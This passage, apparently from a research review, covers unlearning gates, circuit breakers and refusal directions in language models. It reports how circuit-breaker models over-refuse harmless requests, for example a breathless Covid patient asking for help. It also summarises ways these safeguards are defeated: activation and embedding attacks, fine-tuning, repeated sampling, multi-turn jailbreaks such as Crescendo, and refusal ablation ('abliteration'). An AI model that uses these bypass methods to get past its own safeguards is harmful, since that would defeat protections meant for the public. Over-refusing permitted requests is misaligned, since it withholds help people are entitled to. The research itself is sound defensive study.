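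In another experiment, Ren and colleagues attached a forget-set question to an ordinary one, such as where the Eiffel Tower is. The models became worse at the ordinary question, and the combined prompt's vector moved towards the forget-set region. Similarly, a biosecurity preface made an RMU model fail on plant pigments. Any second question might distract a model somewhat, so an unseen question would have been a useful control. Still, the worse answers and the displaced vectors together make it likely that the forgotten material triggers suppression.

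### A gate with its own training signal

If unlearned models detect and suppress anyway, a developer may as well build the two parts deliberately. Ren and colleagues' method, Gated Representation Unlearning (GRUN), freezes the original weights and adds a small module at three of the later layers. It acts on the last token of the input:

h′ = h + g(h)·φ(h)

φ(h) = Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1 that scales φ, the change to the activation. R picks out a few directions, Wh + b is the target value along them, and Rh is the current value. Suppose R is the single direction (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (4, 7), so the current value is 8. If the target value is 1, φ is −7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−4.2, −5.6). A gate of 0.95 moves the activation to about (0.01, 1.68), while a gate of 0.02 moves it only to about (3.92, 6.89).

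The training loss has two terms. The first is any existing unlearning loss, such as GD's or RMU's. The second trains the gate directly, with the label 1 for forget-set text and 0 for retain-set text. The first term also adjusts the gate, so the detector is explicit but not wholly independent of the response. Ren and colleagues spaced out the three layers so that the modules would interfere less with each other.

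The table shows ROUGE-L recall for Llama 3.1 after unlearning 5% of TOFU. The original model scored 0.991 on the forget set and averaged 0.939 across retained questions, real authors and world facts. "IDK" trains the model to say it doesn't know.

| Loss | Forget set, ordinary | Forget set, GRUN | Other questions, ordinary | Other questions, GRUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.703 | 0.843 |
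| NPO | 0.201 | 0.020 | 0.751 | 0.886 |
| IDK | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.672 | 0.905 |

Part of this gain could come from freezing the weights, so Ren and colleagues also removed the gate and kept everything else. The models then retained more ability than after ordinary fine-tuning but forgot less. Adding a gate without its own loss improved forgetting, especially with NPO. Training the gate on the labels improved both forgetting and retained ability.

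Results on hazardous knowledge were mixed. With RMU's loss, Llama 3.1's biology score fell from 69.6% to 49.4% under ordinary training and to 37.2% with GRUN, at almost the same MMLU score. GRUN removed slightly less knowledge from Mistral, which scored 29.3% compared with 25.6% under ordinary training. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't achieve true unlearning.

### Redirecting the answer

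Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, keep detection implicit and choose a more useful response. LUNAR replaces RMU's random target with activations the model already has when it declines to answer:

r = mean of a on reference prompts − mean of a on forget-set prompts

a′ = a + r

Here, a is the output of one MLP block. The reference prompts are either harmful requests that the model refuses or questions about things that don't exist, to which it replies that it has no information. Training changes only the block's output weights, to shift its outputs by r on the forget set while leaving them unchanged on the retain set.

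Shen and colleagues show that this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. Apart from a small regularisation term, the solution adds s(h)·r to the block's output, where s is a linear score fitted to equal 1 on forget-set tokens and 0 on retain-set tokens. If r is (3, 4), a token that scores 0.9 receives (2.7, 3.6) and one that scores 0.05 receives (0.15, 0.2). The ideal LUNAR edit is therefore a linear probe multiplied by a fixed response vector. This is much like GRUN with a simpler gate, except that the probe and the vector are merged into one weight matrix.

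The RMU model described earlier produced gibberish. A LUNAR model, asked when a contract between two fictional companies took effect, named both companies and said it could not determine the date. Models unlearned with GD and NPO invented dates. LUNAR's answer is the best of these for someone asking in good faith, since it neither misleads nor looks like a malfunction. RMU was not among the baselines, so comparing it with LUNAR relies on their similar designs rather than a shared test.

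LUNAR did well against those baselines on PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts. Shen and colleagues combined the share of answers the model should have forgotten but still reproduced with the share it should have retained but lost, so a score of zero is perfect. On Llama-2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8 and the best baseline, DPO, scored 22.8. On TOFU their scores were nearly the same, 14.9 for LUNAR and 15.2 for DPO.

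Shen and colleagues also reported that LUNAR resisted white-box attacks. When they tried to reverse the redirection in Llama-2-7B, they recovered nothing. An independent red-teaming exercise in 2026 produced very different results on a version of the same model with LUNAR applied at one layer. Shen and colleagues had protected several layers, which may explain some of the difference.

| Access | Forgotten answers recovered |
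|---|---|
| Text only, one attempt per question | about 5% |
| Text only, 16 attempts per question | about 30% |
| Activations of the unlearned model | 45% |
| Activations, plus the original model | 100% |
| Further training of the weights | 60% |

The activation attacks defeated the response. The redirection still took place, but the attacker could cancel it and get the model to answer. Further training seems to have defeated the detector. It mostly changed earlier layers, which suggests that forget-set questions no longer produced the activations that triggered the redirection. This training used feedback on how close each answer was to the correct one, so it may have given the model some information about the answers. The activation attacks supplied no answers, so they are better evidence that the model still had the knowledge.

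Repeated sampling needs no special access. If every question had the same independent 5% chance of leaking on each attempt, about 56% of questions (1 − 0.95¹⁶) would leak at least once in 16 attempts. The actual figure was 30%, which suggests that the leaks were concentrated in certain questions.

### Deciding once per input

A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features correspond to recognisable topics, so a developer can try to suppress the ones linked to hazardous biology. The early version of this method suppressed a chosen feature on every token where it was active. This also affected harmless text, because a feature for viruses may be active on a question about vaccination history.

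Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, added a decision about the whole input. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, selects features that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set, then computes:

ρ(x) = tokens on which at least one selected feature fires / all tokens in x

If ρ exceeds a threshold, the method sets all the selected features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. For example, with a threshold of 0.2, a 40-token question with 12 tokens that count toward ρ scores 0.30 and triggers the response. With only one such token, it would score 0.025 and pass unchanged. The threshold is the 95th percentile of ρ on the retain set, so the false-alarm rate on that set is about 5%. Because ρ is an average, a long document with a short hazardous passage may score too low to trigger the response.

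On Gemma 2-2B, the guardrail cut accuracy on the biology questions from 100% to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the earlier method that acts token by token. The original model scored 100% because Muhamed and colleagues used only questions that it answered correctly under every ordering of the options. All three methods kept about 99% of the original MMLU accuracy, measured in the same way.

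They also removed only the decision about the whole input, keeping the features and the suppression the same. Strong suppression still removed the hazardous knowledge, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy. The better detector therefore allowed strong suppression without damaging ordinary answers.

### One gate with two responses

The reverse experiment keeps the detector and changes the response. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) uses a small external text encoder as the gate. The gate compares each question with clusters of forget-set texts and triggers the response if the similarity to any cluster reaches 0.55. The response rotates the model's activations away from the matching clusters without changing the activations' length. Steering cannot disturb the gate because the gate never reads the model's activations.

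Turani and colleagues then kept the same gate and threshold but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse, added to the prompt. Both methods retained the same ability, but refusal scored 0.13 on forgetting and rotation scored 0.68, where higher is better. The score depends on the probability the model gives to the true answer, which an instruction to refuse barely changes. Rotation is therefore better for imitating a model that never saw the data. The score matters less if the aim is only to keep an answer from users, although in this test the model's text also overlapped more with the true answers under refusal (0.80) than under rotation (0.50).

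This is replacement in the full sense, and it works because detection and response don't share a direction. *InstantForget* (2026), a method for removing backdoors, also separates them. It detects suspicious inputs by their distance from normal ones and corrects them with a neutral reset. According to the paper, a direction learned for correcting the output may also be active in clean examples of the class the backdoor targets, so using it as a gate risks false alarms.

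### Setting the threshold

The simplest gate is a prompt classifier. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to recognise prompts about the forgotten topic. When the classifier detects one, the system adds noise to the prompt's token vectors before the main model processes them. Zephyr's biology score fell from 64.2% to 24.7%, about chance, while its MMLU score stayed at 58.9%. The same approach worked on a model with 236 billion parameters without retraining it. It also preserved accuracy in neighbouring subjects. Unlearning several MMLU subjects with RMU cut Zephyr's accuracy in jurisprudence from 74.1% to 37.0%, but the classifier method left that accuracy unchanged.

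Such scores depend on the classifier catching nearly every prompt it should. The version trained on synthetic examples missed 0.9% of WMDP questions, but Liu and colleagues found far more errors on prompts unlike its training data.

| Decision rule | Missed | False alarms, retain set | False alarms, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's default | 26.8% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| Calibrated threshold | 27.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
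| Uncertain prompts count as hazardous | 12.5% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

Calibration removed most false alarms without reducing misses. Treating uncertain prompts as hazardous more than halved the misses but brought many false alarms back. If 27.2% of biology questions got past the gate and were no harder than the rest, Zephyr would score about 0.272 × 64.2 + 0.728 × 24.7 ≈ 35%, well above chance.

In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) introduce ARIA, a gate that computes a score from the model's sparse-autoencoder features as the model writes and replaces the output with "I don't know" when the score reaches a threshold. They prove that the average leak is at most the miss rate times the worst possible leak, and that the average loss of ordinary ability is at most the false-alarm rate times the worst possible loss. The first bound assumes that the replacement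 never leaks, which corresponds to r = 0 in the formula for P(fail) and reduces it to m.

The guarantee covers prompts drawn from the distribution on which the developer measured the miss rate. Attackers choose prompts from outside that distribution, and ordinary users may do so without trying, for example by asking in another language. In *ICCU* (2026), a guardrail classifier handled paraphrased questions but did much worse on translated ones, while a gate built on a multilingual text encoder stayed stable. A developer who finds such a weakness can replace the classifier without retraining the main model. *GUARD* (2025) instead trains its classifier on the main model's own activations, averaged over the prompt, so its gate misses whatever the model fails to represent.

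### Who can remove the gate

All these gates leave the knowledge in the weights. Liu and colleagues state that anyone with open access to the model can bypass their classifier, and Turani and colleagues intend their method for companies that keep the weights private. When the weights are private, a gate can withstand even some retraining. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biology test questions themselves and then tested them with the guardrail in place. The accuracy of a model that had also undergone RMU stayed near 25%, while that of a model protected only by the guardrail gradually rose.

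Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, try to move the gate into the weights. Their method, KIF, first finds an activation signature for a person, a direction d that separates prompts about that person from random noise. A temporary module then applies:

h′ = h + α·g·(h·d)d

Here g rises from 0 to 1 as the activation's score along d passes a threshold, and α starts at −1, so a fully open gate performs directional ablation. KIF records the suppressed answers, trains an adapter (a small set of extra weights) to prefer them to the original answers, and then discards the module.

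On TOFU, KIF scored 0.99, where 1 is best, on a statistical test of whether the resulting model differs from one never trained on the forget set. The strongest earlier method tested scored 0.45. Mahmood and colleagues call the outcome "true erasure" when the model rarely names the person and gives the name little probability early in its answer. By that standard, they class an 8-billion-parameter Llama as having erased the knowledge and a 3-billion-parameter one as only suppressing it. But a well-trained suppressor would also make the name improbable, so the measure can't establish erasure. Mahmood and colleagues didn't test the models with jailbreaks or further training, which would be a harder test. Discarding the module also removes the adjustable threshold, so a developer who finds too many misses or false alarms has to retrain the adapter.

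## Circuit breakers

RMU scrambles a model's activations on chosen topics. In 2024, Zou and colleagues extended the idea to harmful answers in general with a method called representation rerouting. Ordinary refusal training mostly teaches a model to begin its answer with a refusal, so an attacker who gets past that opening can still get the rest of the harmful answer. Rerouting is meant to disrupt the model's activations while it writes such an answer, as a circuit breaker cuts the current when there is a fault.

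### Harmful answers without their requests

The method replaces RMU's forget set with a circuit-breaker set of harmful text. To build it, Zou and colleagues had a model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then removed any that closely resembled their test questions. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and XSTest, a collection of prompts for testing exaggerated refusal.

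Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most harmful requests. When it reads one, its activations may be those of a model about to refuse, even if a harmful answer follows in the training text. Training on those activations would disrupt the representations behind refusal instead of those behind harmful output. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and kept the answers, so that the model would process harmful text without a request to refuse. Adding this text to the training data cut average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5% in their ablation.

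The retain set also includes refusals of harmful requests. Leaving these out lowered attack success further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable. The finished model should still refuse a harmful request, and its activations should be scrambled if it produces a harmful answer. The triggers for these two safeguards overlap, because when an example in the circuit-breaker set includes the request, training scrambles the activations on the request too.

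### The two losses

Zou and colleagues compare the original activation h with the activation in training, h′, at layers 10 and 20:

rerouting loss = ReLU(cos(h, h′)) on circuit-breaker text

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖ on retain text

total loss = c₁ · rerouting loss + c₂ · retain loss

The cosine is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

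Suppose h is (4, 3) for a harmful token. If training has moved it to (3, 4), the dot product is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the loss is 24/25 = 0.96. At (−3, 4), the dot product and the loss are both zero. At (−4, −3), the cosine is −1, but ReLU makes the loss zero, so turning the vector past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. For a harmless token that has drifted from (1, 2) to (4, 6), the retain loss is the distance between the two points, which is 5.

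The weights c₁ and c₂ change during training. At step t of T:

c₁ = α(1 − t/2T)

c₂ = α · t/2T

For Llama-3, α was 10 and T was 150. The weights start at 10 and 0 and end at 5 and 5, so early training is almost all disruption, and later training repairs the damage to ordinary text. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and the two tokens above would give a total loss of 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 5 = 19.7. The run took 20 minutes on one GPU.

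Unlike RMU, rerouting has no fixed target and accepts any vector at right angles to the original. Each token's activation has 4,096 numbers, so a huge range of vectors qualifies. The loss also doesn't require the original content to disappear. If training adds a vector at right angles to the original activation h and ten times as long, the cosine falls to 1/√101, about 0.10, but the sum still contains all of h. Zou and colleagues found that activations often became much longer when the breaker fired, although the loss doesn't reward length. Part of the harmful answer may therefore survive, as it did in RMU models, and an ablation like Arditi and Chughtai's could test this.

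Zou and colleagues also tried other responses with the same kind of data. RMU's loss failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral-7B, RMU lowered average attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for rerouting, but the model scored 7.1 instead of 7.5 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation. On Llama-3, a loss with a new random target at every step left attack success at 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for rerouting. The MT-Bench scores were the same. A developer can therefore choose a different response, but each choice needs its own training run, as with RA².

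### The results of 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with plain requests and with nine kinds of attack. None of the attacks had been part of the training.

| | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Plain requests | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
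| Requests rewritten by another model | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker steers activations away from refusal | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

The steering attack suppresses refusal directly and got a harmful answer from the original Llama-3 nine times in ten. It rarely worked on the rerouted model, so the circuit breaker must do more than strengthen the same refusal. Circuit breaking also worked on a model that takes images, where it cut the success rate of white-box image attacks from 91.0% to 14.3%. When an attacker forced an agent to begin a harmful action, it reduced compliance from 82% to 14%.

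### Recognising attacks and recognising harm

Zou and colleagues contrast their method with defences that try to detect attacks. In their view, the activations that produce a harmful answer don't depend on the attack that elicited it, so a developer needs to cover only the harmful outputs, not every input that might lead to them.

The results support half of this. The model withstood many attacks it had never seen, so it didn't need examples of each attack. But it still has to detect harmful content, or it would scramble everything. Zou and colleagues' experiments show this detection. They divided the circuit-breaker set into six categories of harm and trained a separate Llama-3 model on each. Every model did well on its own category, and its performance on the others depended largely on their similarity to its training data. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, generalised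 better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

The timing of the response is further evidence. When Zou and colleagues supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the activations changed sharply while the model was still reading it. When they disguised a key word in the opening given to Mistral, the activations changed only after the model had started to write. The detector missed the disguised opening but responded to the model's own continuation. This is the advantage of monitoring the whole answer, though only a handful of examples support it.

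Zou and colleagues point out that a probe could detect whether the breaker has fired, stop the output and show the user a message. This would keep the learned detector and replace the gibberish with a more useful response, without retraining.

### Probes trained on the same data

In the same paper, Zou and colleagues compared the rerouted model directly with explicit detectors. They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to distinguish activations on the circuit-breaker set from those on the retain set. The probes checked every token of the answer, and if any token scored above the threshold, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. To make the comparison fair, they set the thresholds so that the probes refused about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted model did. These requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

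| | No added safeguard | Linear probe | Neural probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: ordinary requests refused | 2.0% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Mistral: plain harmful requests answered | 57.8% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 4.9% |
| Mistral: average over five conditions | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3: ordinary requests refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3: plain harmful requests answered | 12.4% | 6.6% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
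| Llama-3: average over five conditions | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

Rerouting performed best, but the neural probe came close and did better on Mistral against two of the four attacks. Much of the gap on Mistral comes from plain requests, which involved no attempt to deceive either safeguard.

Stopping the output whenever the probe fires makes r zero, so no other response could be more reliable. If rerouting let fewer harmful answers through than the probe did, its training must have either produced a better detector or made the model less harmful even when the detector didn't fire.

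Zou and colleagues caution that the attackers didn't know about the probes and didn't optimise against them. The white-box attacks optimised inputs against the model's weights, which contain the breaker but not the probe. The probes' figures therefore probably make them look more robust than they are.

### What the rerouted model does with a harmful request

An outside researcher who had publicly doubted that rerouting would beat probes spent a day running the released code and models. The linear-probe results held up, apart from a small data-processing error that made little difference, and the researcher conceded that the prediction had been wrong. The rerouted Llama-3 by far most often refused at once and seldom started a harmful answer and then broke off, so the researcher described it as a surprisingly strong classifier of harmful prompts.

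Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) give examples of this in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They put five harmful requests directly to the same model, which gave an ordinary refusal to four and gibberish to one. Some of this refusal behavior comes from the original Llama-3, which also refused most plain requests. Still, the model mostly refuses plain requests, and the scrambling appears to be a backup.

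That weakens the case that scrambling explains rerouting's lead over probes. In the discussion of the replication, another commenter suggested that the lead might come from the number of trainable parameters. Rerouting adjusts adapters in every layer up to layer 20, while a linear probe learns a single set of weights on finished activations. Training the same adapters together with a classifier, while keeping the retain loss, would test this. The researcher had tried a quick version without that loss, and it did worse than the linear probe. But the trial is inconclusive, because larger classifiers overfit easily and the retain loss might have prevented this.

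The researcher attributed the difference to tuning, thinking it would be odd if training a model to scramble harmful text taught it to recognise such text better than training a classifier to recognise it. Zou and colleagues had found settings that worked well for rerouting, and probes might do as well if someone put as much effort into tuning them. Small choices matter a good deal. For instance, taking the highest score among an answer's tokens worked much better than averaging the scores.

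A comparison on a different task favours this explanation. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) wanted models that perform only certain tasks and refuse everything else. They built a stronger probe than Zou and colleagues had used, which reads activations from every layer instead of just one.

| Permitted tasks | Method | Permitted requests refused | Unfamiliar off-topic requests refused |
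|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and text generation | Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% |
| Classification and text generation | Probe | 19% | 91% |
| Mathematics and programming | Circuit breakers | 16% | 96% |
| Mathematics and programming | Probe | 4% | 93% |

Neither circuit breakers nor the probe is clearly better. The model with circuit breakers refused no more permitted requests than the same model given only an instruction to stay on topic, so its refusals of permitted requests probably came from the instruction. The probe was also among the most robust methods under black-box attack, though it tended to refuse too much.

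Yunis and colleagues found circuit breakers hard to tune. The best layers differed from model to model, and a few more or fewer training steps could change the results drastically. A well-tuned breaker may therefore beat a quickly built probe because of the tuning alone. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns whether text is off topic rather than whether it is harmful, but tuning still seems the most likely of the three explanations.

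### Refusals of harmless requests

Rerouting raised Llama-3's refusals of harmless WildChat requests from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a blog post from July 2024, reports a much larger rise on OR-Bench, from 4% to 38.5%. The two results are compatible because OR-Bench consists of harmless requests designed to sound suspicious, while WildChat records requests people happened to make. In the discussion under the post, one of its writers reported rechecking 200 WildChat requests and getting rates similar to those of Zou and colleagues.

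These refusals are false alarms, so the fault lies in the detector. In one example from the comments on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, the rerouted model refused to help someone with Covid who could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". In another, it refused to respond to a remark about a neighbour who deals drugs, to which the original Llama-3 had replied with sympathy. The replication found that the model would not write a persuasive article in favour of military conscription in the United States but would write one against it.

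One commenter's explanation is that rerouting makes the model respond to words such as "illegal" rather than to the request as a whole. Another commenter noted that the model also caught harmful requests translated into French and a euphemistic question about killing one's boss that contains no such word, so this can't be the full explanation.

Some of the gain in robustness may come from a lower detection threshold rather than a better ability to distinguish harm. The same may be true of rerouting's lead over probes. Zou and colleagues matched the two methods' false alarms on WildChat, where rerouting's refusals seem cautious but reasonable. If the probes refused fewer OR-Bench prompts at the same threshold, part of rerouting's lead came from refusals that the matching didn't count. Repeating the comparison with thresholds matched on OR-Bench would show how large that part is.

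If a model refuses oddly worded requests, such as one for help installing Python without unauthorised access, it may not matter to most users, and one commenter doubted that it matters. It matters more to people whose ordinary work sounds suspicious, such as doctors who ask about overdoses.

### The same answer in a longer conversation

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-message attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied Crescendo, an attack that needs only text access and leads up to a harmful answer over several harmless-looking messages. In automated tests with ten harmful goals, Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the original Llama-3 and 54.2% against the version with the circuit breaker. The breaker made only a modest difference here, whereas in Zou and colleagues' tests it had brought average attack success down to 3.8%.

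To find out why, they examined five successful conversations. They trained a small neural probe on the rerouted model's activations, using the circuit-breaker and retain sets, and it correctly classified 99.9% of unseen tokens from single-message examples. They then gave the model the same harmful final answer with different numbers of the preceding exchanges. The more exchanges they included, the fewer of the answer's tokens the probe classified as harmful. In four of the five cases, most of the drop came when they included a second exchange. When they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose again.

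The words of the answer were identical, and only the context changed. This result contradicts the premise that the activations behind a harmful answer are the same however an attacker elicits it.

The probe's low scores also show that the failure was in detection, not response. In the rerouted model, the probe's two classes are roughly scrambled and unscrambled activations, so a low score means that the breaker didn't fire. If the response had failed, the activations would have been scrambled but the text would have stayed coherent. The original Llama-3 showed the same trend, which suggests that the breaker inherited a weakness in how the model represents these answers.

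Further experiments tested which part of the conversation was responsible. Presenting the whole exchange as one long user message made almost no difference, so whether the model treats the earlier answers as its own matters little. Hiding those answers raised the share of harmful responses in some conversations but barely changed it in others, where the user's messages were probably enough on their own.

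Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be responding to some other difference between long conversations and its short training examples. Five conversations from one type of attack are also a small sample. The evidence for the diagnosis would be stronger if training the detector better, without changing the response, stopped such attacks.

### Retraining the boundary

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, ran an experiment of this kind. They kept the rerouting loss and changed what surrounded it. First they added harmful multi-turn conversations to the circuit-breaker set. Then they added helpful answers to borderline harmless questions, such as how a drug damages the body, to the retain set. Finally they added a third loss:

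separation loss = ReLU(cos(r′, b))

Here b is the original model's activation on a borderline harmless answer, and r′ is the activation on a refusal in the model being trained. Rerouted harmful text mostly ends up near refusals, so moving refusals to a right angle from borderline text also separates harmful text from borderline text. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B at each of these steps. ActorAttack is another multi-turn attack. OR-Bench and XSTest measure refusals of harmless requests.

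| Training | ActorAttack success | OR-Bench refusals | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Rerouting, single-message data | 63.0% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| With multi-turn harmful data | 15.5% | 34.0% | 20.4% |
| With borderline harmless data | 15.5% | 6.3% | 18.0% |
| With the separation loss | 17.5% | 5.3% | 10.4% |

Multi-turn data alone cut attack success from 63.0% to 15.5%. The scrambling could evidently stop these answers once training had taught the model when to apply it, which supports the view that the detector had been at fault. But the same data made the detector fire on far more harmless requests.

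The last two steps removed most of those false alarms and raised attack success by only two points. The OR-Bench figure overstates the method's performance, because the borderline training questions came from the same source as the test. On XSTest, whose questions are handwritten, the separation loss accounted for most of the reduction in false alarms. Adding more and more borderline data could not replace that loss, because attack success then rose sharply.

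On Llama-3, the method reduced OR-Bench refusals from 36% under retrained circuit breakers to 8%, the same as the original model, while ActorAttack success was 16.5% with both. Refusals on PHTest fell from 52.0% to 28.7%, still well above the original model's 13.7%. Lu and colleagues thus came close to improving the detector without changing the response. But each row of the table is a separate training run over the whole safeguard, so the response may also have shifted slightly.

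The results for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, are harder to interpret. On a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, ordinary circuit breakers lowered attack success on HarmBench only from 55.4% to 52.8%, while the version with the separation loss lowered it to 13.3%. The ordinary version also refused few harmless requests. Either a detector that seldom fires or scrambling too weak to disrupt the answer would produce this pattern.

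### Stronger attacks

Other evaluations used stronger attacks without lengthening the conversation. Zou and colleagues tested an attack in which someone with white-box access alters the vectors that enter the model's first layer. It succeeded 15.7% of the time against the rerouted Mistral and 9.6% against the rerouted Llama-3. A re-evaluation in July 2024 improved the attack without using more compute, raising the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%, respectively. When the attacker could draw several answers per request and needed only one to be harmful, the success rate reached 100% on both models.

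Few real attackers can alter a model's input vectors, and Zou and colleagues called this an unrealistically strong test. But other attacks succeeded using only text. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* describes fluent prompts, found with white-box access, that easily broke the rerouted Llama-3. A simpler attack in the same post worked on the one example tried, though commenters objected that one success is little evidence of how much harder rerouting makes an attack. Zou and colleagues had also released Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods and had an average attack success rate of 0.8%. A comment on *Breaking Circuit Breakers* said that someone jailbroke Cygnet within three hours. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reported adaptive attacks that succeeded against circuit breakers on every HarmBench request tested.

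None of these success rates distinguishes attacks that evaded the detector from attacks that overcame the scrambling. This is unusually easy to check with circuit breakers because the original model is available for comparison. An evaluator could run both models on the text of a successful attack and compute the cosine similarity between their activations at layers 10 and 20. A value near 1 would mean that the breaker never fired, while a value near zero with a coherent harmful answer would mean that it fired and the model answered anyway.

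## Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Ordinary refusal training, unlike circuit breaking, doesn't reroute activations in a way that an evaluator can check for, so researchers have looked for directions in the model's activations that correspond to detection and response. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal, and many people assumed it also represented harm. Work since 2025 suggests that this direction is mostly part of the response and that detection uses a different one.

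### The refusal direction

Chat software wraps each message in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. Arditi and colleagues ran models on harmful and harmless instructions and computed the difference in mean activations at each layer and each template token after the instruction. This gave them many candidate directions, and they kept the one that worked best as an intervention. Ablating it had to stop refusals of harmful requests and leave other answers nearly unchanged, and adding it had to cause refusals of harmless requests.

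They found such a direction in all 13 chat models they tried, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The ablation barely reduced general ability, apart from lower scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Anyone with the weights can also make the ablation permanent, and many open models now have public "abliterated" copies with refusal removed this way.

The recipe compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, so people understandably thought the direction represented harm. Some used a prompt's score along it to measure harmfulness. Even *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025), which disputes that refusal has a single direction, calls the extracted vector a "harmfulness direction".

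A well-trained model refuses nearly all harmful prompts and answers nearly all harmless ones, so the two sets differ in both harmfulness and refusal. Suppose harmfulness adds (3, 0) to an activation and the decision to refuse adds (0, 4). The difference between the sets' mean activations is then (3, 4), which mixes the two. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a steering method, instead takes the difference between harmful prompts that the model refuses and harmful prompts that it answers. In the example this gives (0, 4), the refusal part alone. Real prompts won't separate harmfulness from refusal so cleanly, since the harmful prompts that a model answers may be milder than the ones it refuses.

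The two readings lead to different repairs. A jailbreak that lowers a request's score along a harm direction has made the detector miss the request, which raises m. If the direction encodes only the decision to refuse, the detector may have worked perfectly, and the failure counts toward r.

### Reading the same request at two tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens that follow the instruction were removed. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the template. At both positions, the model has processed the user's whole request.

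Zhao and colleagues sorted requests without jailbreaks into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. They used the two groups that the model handled correctly, refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, as reference clusters. They then checked which cluster the mishandled requests were closer to.

| Mishandled requests | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
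|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

For instance, if the harmful cluster is centred on (4, 6) and the harmless one on (1, 2), an answered harmful request at (3, 5) lies 1.4 units from the first centre and 3.6 from the second. So the model represents the request as harmful at the instruction's last token, yet answers it. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They also examined the other template tokens and a few tokens before them, but the last instruction token was the only position where answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones were both grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

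When the model answers a harmful request of this kind, the link or the response has failed. The refused harmless requests are more surprising, because over-refusal looks like a false alarm by the detector. If the model has already classified the request as harmless, the fault lies somewhere between the detector and the refusal, and adjusting the detector's threshold won't help.

Clusters alone are weak evidence for this, partly because the last token of an instruction may reflect how the sentence ends more than what it asks for. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at this position in 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the identity of the final token explained the prompts' scores. Differences between data sets make this worse. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer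 (2026) found that all the harmful prompts in one standard collection ended in a full stop, while almost none of the harmless prompts in another did. A classifier using only final punctuation scored an AUC above 0.99. Harmful requests from one source tend to end the same way whether or not the model answers them, so punctuation could produce the pattern in the middle column of the table.

The other reason, which Zhao and colleagues raise themselves, concerns the last column. The later position might also encode harmfulness, but incorrectly for the mishandled requests. The model would then answer some harmful requests because it had come to represent them as harmless. To rule this out, they had to change the activations and see what the model did.

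### Asking the model whether the request is harmful

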